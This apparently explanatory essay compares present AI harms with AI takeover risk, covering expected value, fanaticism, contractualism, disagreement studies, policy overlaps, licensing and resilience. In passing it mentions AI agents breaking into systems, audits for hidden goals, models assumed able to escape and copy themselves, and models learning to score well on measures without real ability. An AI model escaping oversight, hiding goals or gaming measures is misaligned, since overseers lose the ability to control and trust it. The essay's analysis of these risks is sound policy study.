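Nobody can measure reductions this small. Researchers can tell how well seat belts work by comparing many crashes in which people wore them with many in which people didn't. To detect a fall from 10% to 9.999875% in the same way, they would need close to a trillion Earths with the programme and as many without it.

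The alternative is to multiply guesses. Someone might put the risk at 10%, the chance that the research succeeds at 1 in 1,000, and the share of the risk that success would remove at 1 in 80. That gives 1.25 in a million. But if each guess is a little more than twice too high, the result is ten times too high and the certain rescue is the better choice. The research could even increase the risk, for instance if work meant to make AI safer also made it more capable.

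Skilled forecasters struggle with questions about AI that are much easier than estimating the chance of a takeover. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. One miss doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned badly, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But that question had a clear answer and a deadline three years away, and there is no reason to expect more accuracy from estimates that put the chance of takeover at a few in a million.

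### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value also has a problem that better measurement wouldn't fix. It ranks even the smallest chance of a benefit above any certain benefit, provided the uncertain one is large enough. Philosophers call accepting this "fanaticism."

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard it is to avoid trading a near-certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and makes success only 0.1% less likely, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person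 almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of these unwelcome features:

- It is reckless, and gives up a sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- It is timid, and lets people turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

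The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responded in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can stop using formal decision theory when the values get huge, since they managed without it for most of history. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that refusing to be fanatical has severe drawbacks too. One is that the right choice may depend on events that neither option affects. For example, if extra happiness counts for less the more of it the world has already contained, we might need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing a charity.

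Whether any of this applies to an AI takeover depends on how likely one is. Paul Christiano's estimate for the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and nobody thinks a 10% chance of dying is too small to worry about. The Bentham's Bulldog blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* suggests that people should be very reluctant to dismiss any risk above about 1 in 10,000 in this way.

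But one programme may not reduce a large risk by much, and the reduction in the invented example is tiny. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, replies that ordinary life is full of bets on small chances. It is hard to find a principle that rules out work against extinction without also ruling out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American's vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, which is far below 1.25 in a million. Kokotajlo also thought it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence very soon, so his present case doesn't depend on chances that small.

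### Who has a claim to help?

Adding up lives ignores who the people are. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public would send money for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation but would hardly react to news that worse hospitals would slightly increase preventable deaths. The difference in response could be bias, since the people who die in the worse hospitals are just as real, but some philosophers think bias doesn't fully explain it.

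In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that each person's objection must be considered separately, not added to other people's. Johann Frick applies this approach to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), judging each person's claim by their prospects before the outcome is known. In the invented example, each of 8 billion people gains an extra 1.25-in-a-million chance of survival. If the certain rescue is a vaccine for 10 million people, each of them gains an extra 1-in-1,000 chance, so each claim is 800 times as strong. If it saves 10,000 people who are already trapped, their claims are even stronger.

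But this reasoning can lead us to ignore enormous numbers of people. It seems to favour saving one person from certain death over sparing everyone on Earth a 1% risk of death, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. It also doesn't neatly separate the two fears about AI, because near-term harms don't always have identifiable victims. Robert Dillon, whom police in Florida arrested after a false face match, is an identifiable victim, but a graduate who can't find work because of AI usually isn't and may not know that AI was the reason.

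People also owe more to those they have harmed than to strangers. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed a duty to make up for past wrongs separately from the duty to do good. Police who jail the wrong person owe that person compensation, even if the money could save lives elsewhere. On this view, an AI company can't excuse bad conditions for the people who label its data by pointing to its research on preventing human extinction.

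This makes clear what police and AI companies owe, but it gives less guidance to a foundation that has harmed nobody. Ross also thought the duty not to injure people was generally stricter than the duty to help them. That counts against a company that believes its product might kill everyone, because it is exposing billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. But Ross allowed one duty to override another when enough was at stake, so in his view repair doesn't always have to come first.

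### What people can't undo and what they can change

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and human history might continue for a very long time. A permanent AI takeover could end that future without killing anyone.

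Irreversibility is also a reason to act before the evidence is complete, since there would be no chance to correct the mistake afterward. But precautions can be irreversible too, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). A world authority set up to stop dangerous AI might never give up its powers. Present harms are also often permanent for the person who suffers them. Someone who spends 50 days in jail doesn't get them back, even with compensation. And if smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, reducing them has some of the long-term value of preventing one.

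Effective altruists add that a problem's size isn't enough to tell donors where their money will do most good. In *Doing Good Better* (2015), the philosopher William MacAskill asks how large a problem is, how neglected it is and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra resources would bring. 80,000 Hours expresses the idea roughly like this:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

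Neglect matters because an extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% for a field that spends $1 billion. However, incomplete figures on charitable funding suggest donors give broadly similar amounts to work on catastrophe and on present harms, so neglect isn't a clear reason to prioritise either.

Present harms are often easier to fix, which is a reason to work on them. Police can stop arresting people based on a face match, and Detroit's police have agreed to. Researchers don't know how to control a superintelligence, and Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has a better than even chance of working. A typical research project on control is therefore less likely to succeed than work on present harms, though any success would be worth more. But present harms can be harder to fix than they look, because the people who benefit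 from a surveillance system may not want to fix it.

### What opponents disagree about

Better evidence would do little to settle these arguments if they came down to a clash of values. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find where opposing arguments about AI diverge. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the reasoning steps behind each, from transcripts of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 combined their answers.

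The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement. They also added premises that speakers had left unstated. Then they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same subject and looked for where they conflicted. The researchers concentrated on "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

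They compared each type's share of these root disagreements with its share of all premises. If premises about values were just as likely as other premises to be root disagreements, the two shares for values would be equal.

| Type of premise | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Extinction: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
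| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects many good AI systems to keep a bad one in check, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

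Values played a larger part in one dispute about jobs. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread without government help, and about what society owes the people who lose out if AI makes it richer on average. Wage data could help with the first question but not the second.

Many opponents reached compatible conclusions. On extinction, 82% of the optimistic and pessimistic pairs reached incompatible conclusions. Only 37% did on jobs, because a person can consistently believe that AI will destroy many jobs and that it will make society richer.

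The study's podcast guests with a technical background may talk about mechanisms more than the public does. Two human reviewers approved 196 of 200 arguments extracted by the models, but they did not check whether the models classified the disagreements correctly. The most important limit for choosing between the two fears is that the study compared optimists with pessimists about extinction and, separately, about jobs, but did not compare people who put extinction first with people who put jobs first. Those two groups may well disagree more about values, such as how much future generations count.

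Still, the result is a good reason to fund research. Better evidence about how quickly AI is improving would help with both questions, whatever weight a person gives to each.

### Policies that help with both

Some policies don't require lawmakers to choose. They mostly make it easier to discover what AI is doing and to hold someone responsible.

| Policy | Use against present harms | Use against loss of control | Main weakness |
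| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Reveals repeated faults, such as false face matches | Reveals break-ins by AI agents before a worse one happens | A narrow definition can leave out important cases |
| Outside audits | Can test for bias and privacy failures | Can test for dangerous abilities and hidden goals | Auditors may lack time, access or power |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Gives companies a reason to prevent smaller disasters | Nobody can collect damages after a takeover |
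| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff expose unlawful surveillance or bad working conditions | Lets staff expose hidden risks | May not cover conduct that is dangerous but legal |

Whether these policies work depends on their details. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's duty to report serious incidents with AI systems might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The company isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, there was no public sign of a serious enough violation of fundamental rights, and the law seems to count only physical damage to property. The European Commission has recognised this mismatch in its guidelines for general-purpose models.

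Audits can be weak too, even when the law requires them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models before release, but couldn't block them. If the centre missed its deadline, a company could go ahead with the release. The institute notes that with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Embedded evaluators could see more, but they can't block a release either.

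Liability works best for harms that are common and easy to trace. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extending it by letting courts award extra damages when an AI causes a small disaster that could easily have been a very large one. Companies would then have a financial reason to prevent catastrophes that no court could deal with afterwards. Courts would have to decide how bad a near miss might have been, which again requires estimating small probabilities.

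OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them. A ban on such agreements would help a whistleblower reporting biased software as much as one who feared extinction.

The companies also sometimes combine the two concerns. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating the most capable AI alongside one for dealing with job losses, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

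### A conflict: licensing the most capable models

Other policies reduce one danger but could increase another. In June, Dario Amodei called for rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Leading models would have to pass rigorous tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. A company would in effect need a licence for each new model.

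The case for licensing is that a regulator could keep a model from the public with one decision if a test showed that it could take over computers or help build a biological weapon. There are only about five leading developers, so regulators could know each of them well. Testing before release wouldn't stop a takeover that began inside a company, so a licence would also have to cover training and internal use.

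The cost of meeting the rules falls unevenly. If it were, hypothetically, $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $40 million would spend half. The large company can pay easily and gains protection from a competitor. Critics therefore say that safety campaigns help OpenAI and Anthropic keep their position. Johnston (2026) replies in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that many of the people spreading this charge are industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to oppose regulation. Whatever their motives, the same cost would still take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

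Open-weight models sharpen the conflict. Nobody can switch off every downloaded copy of a model, so requiring that regulators be able to reverse a release would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Publishing weights lets universities study the models and hospitals use them without sending patients' data to a supplier, and it gives customers an alternative to a few large firms. It also lets criminals retrain a model to ignore its safeguards.

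An American ban might not keep the capability out of reach for long, because China's best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. If China kept publishing models, American licensing might delay access by a few months, which defenders could use to fix weaknesses in important software. The delay would be longer if China joined in.

Whether to support licensing depends partly on how likely a person thinks each kind of disaster is. Suppose licensing would lower the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point but raise the chance of a permanent human dictatorship by half a point, because fewer people would control the best AI. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should support it. But someone who thinks a takeover was never likely should oppose it, because it would add to the risk of dictatorship for little or no benefit. People who mainly care about present harms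 have a further reason to hesitate, since less competition could mean higher prices and more powerful employers.

Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by applying the rules only to the few most capable models, paying for the tests out of taxes, and letting companies publish weights after a model has been in use for six months without serious problems. Some conflict would remain, because some faults take longer than six months to appear.

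A narrower rule might appeal to people on both sides. Narayanan argued in September that regulators should worry less about how large or capable a model is and more about whether AI is building its successor without human involvement. Amodei proposed speed limits in November with the same aim. Such a rule wouldn't burden small companies that publish models but don't run automated research on that scale. Regulators would need to monitor work inside the companies to enforce it, though, and "human involvement" could mean anything from carefully reviewing the work to approving it without review.

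### The missing quadrant

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think people have been choosing between two mistakes. They chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously people take the obstacles that slow its effects.

Some people expect superintelligence to remove those obstacles. They include many AI executives and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow AI's progress because they think little else could protect society. Others want technology to fit around existing professions and institutions. They understand the obstacles well but, according to Kapoor and colleagues, can end up defending the status quo for its own sake. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in another group, which they consider too small, that takes both AI and the obstacles seriously.

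Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may predict cures for nearly every disease, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials, but they also want to ask how to make them faster without making them unsafe.

They call resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central. Narayanan explained the idea in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk. He said people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself. If safety depends on no model ever managing this, one failure could be disastrous.

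Better security and stronger institutions largely avoid the choice between present and future harms, because they would be useful whether or not AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Stronger computer security, for example, protects a hospital from today's criminals and from a future swarm of AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI did turn out to resemble earlier technologies, whose main harms included inequality.

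Kapoor and colleagues consider whether AI could automate AI research. They see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can easily check and open-ended work. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers this kind of argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do a video editor's job. But Patel thinks progress in AI research is easy to check, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI that is good only at this research could then produce models that are better at everything else.

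Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that the main difficulty is choosing the right measure, because models learn to do well on a measure without gaining the ability it was meant to track. Patel replies that a real breakthrough shows up on many measures at once. For instance, the design behind today's language models was developed to improve translation but proved useful for almost everything. This is a good answer to the claim that AI research can't be automated, but it doesn't show that automating it would make hospitals or governments change any faster.

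*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, goes further. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that present estimates of what it can't do will no longer matter. If that is right, resilience might come too late, because institutions take years to reform, or be too weak, because measures such as better passwords won't stop a superintelligence. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) doubt that society could cope even with less drastic change, because they argue it has already lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently.

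Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Someone who gives even modest weight to the AI Futures Project's forecast could therefore support a slowdown as well as resilience. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks the sceptics have no decisive argument against superintelligence arriving soon and that this should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

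In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both still think the world needs a serious plan. Raising the probability from 20% to 50% makes a precaution against that outcome two and a half times as valuable. That is a smaller difference than the tenfold error that can result from three slightly optimistic guesses about how well the precaution would work.
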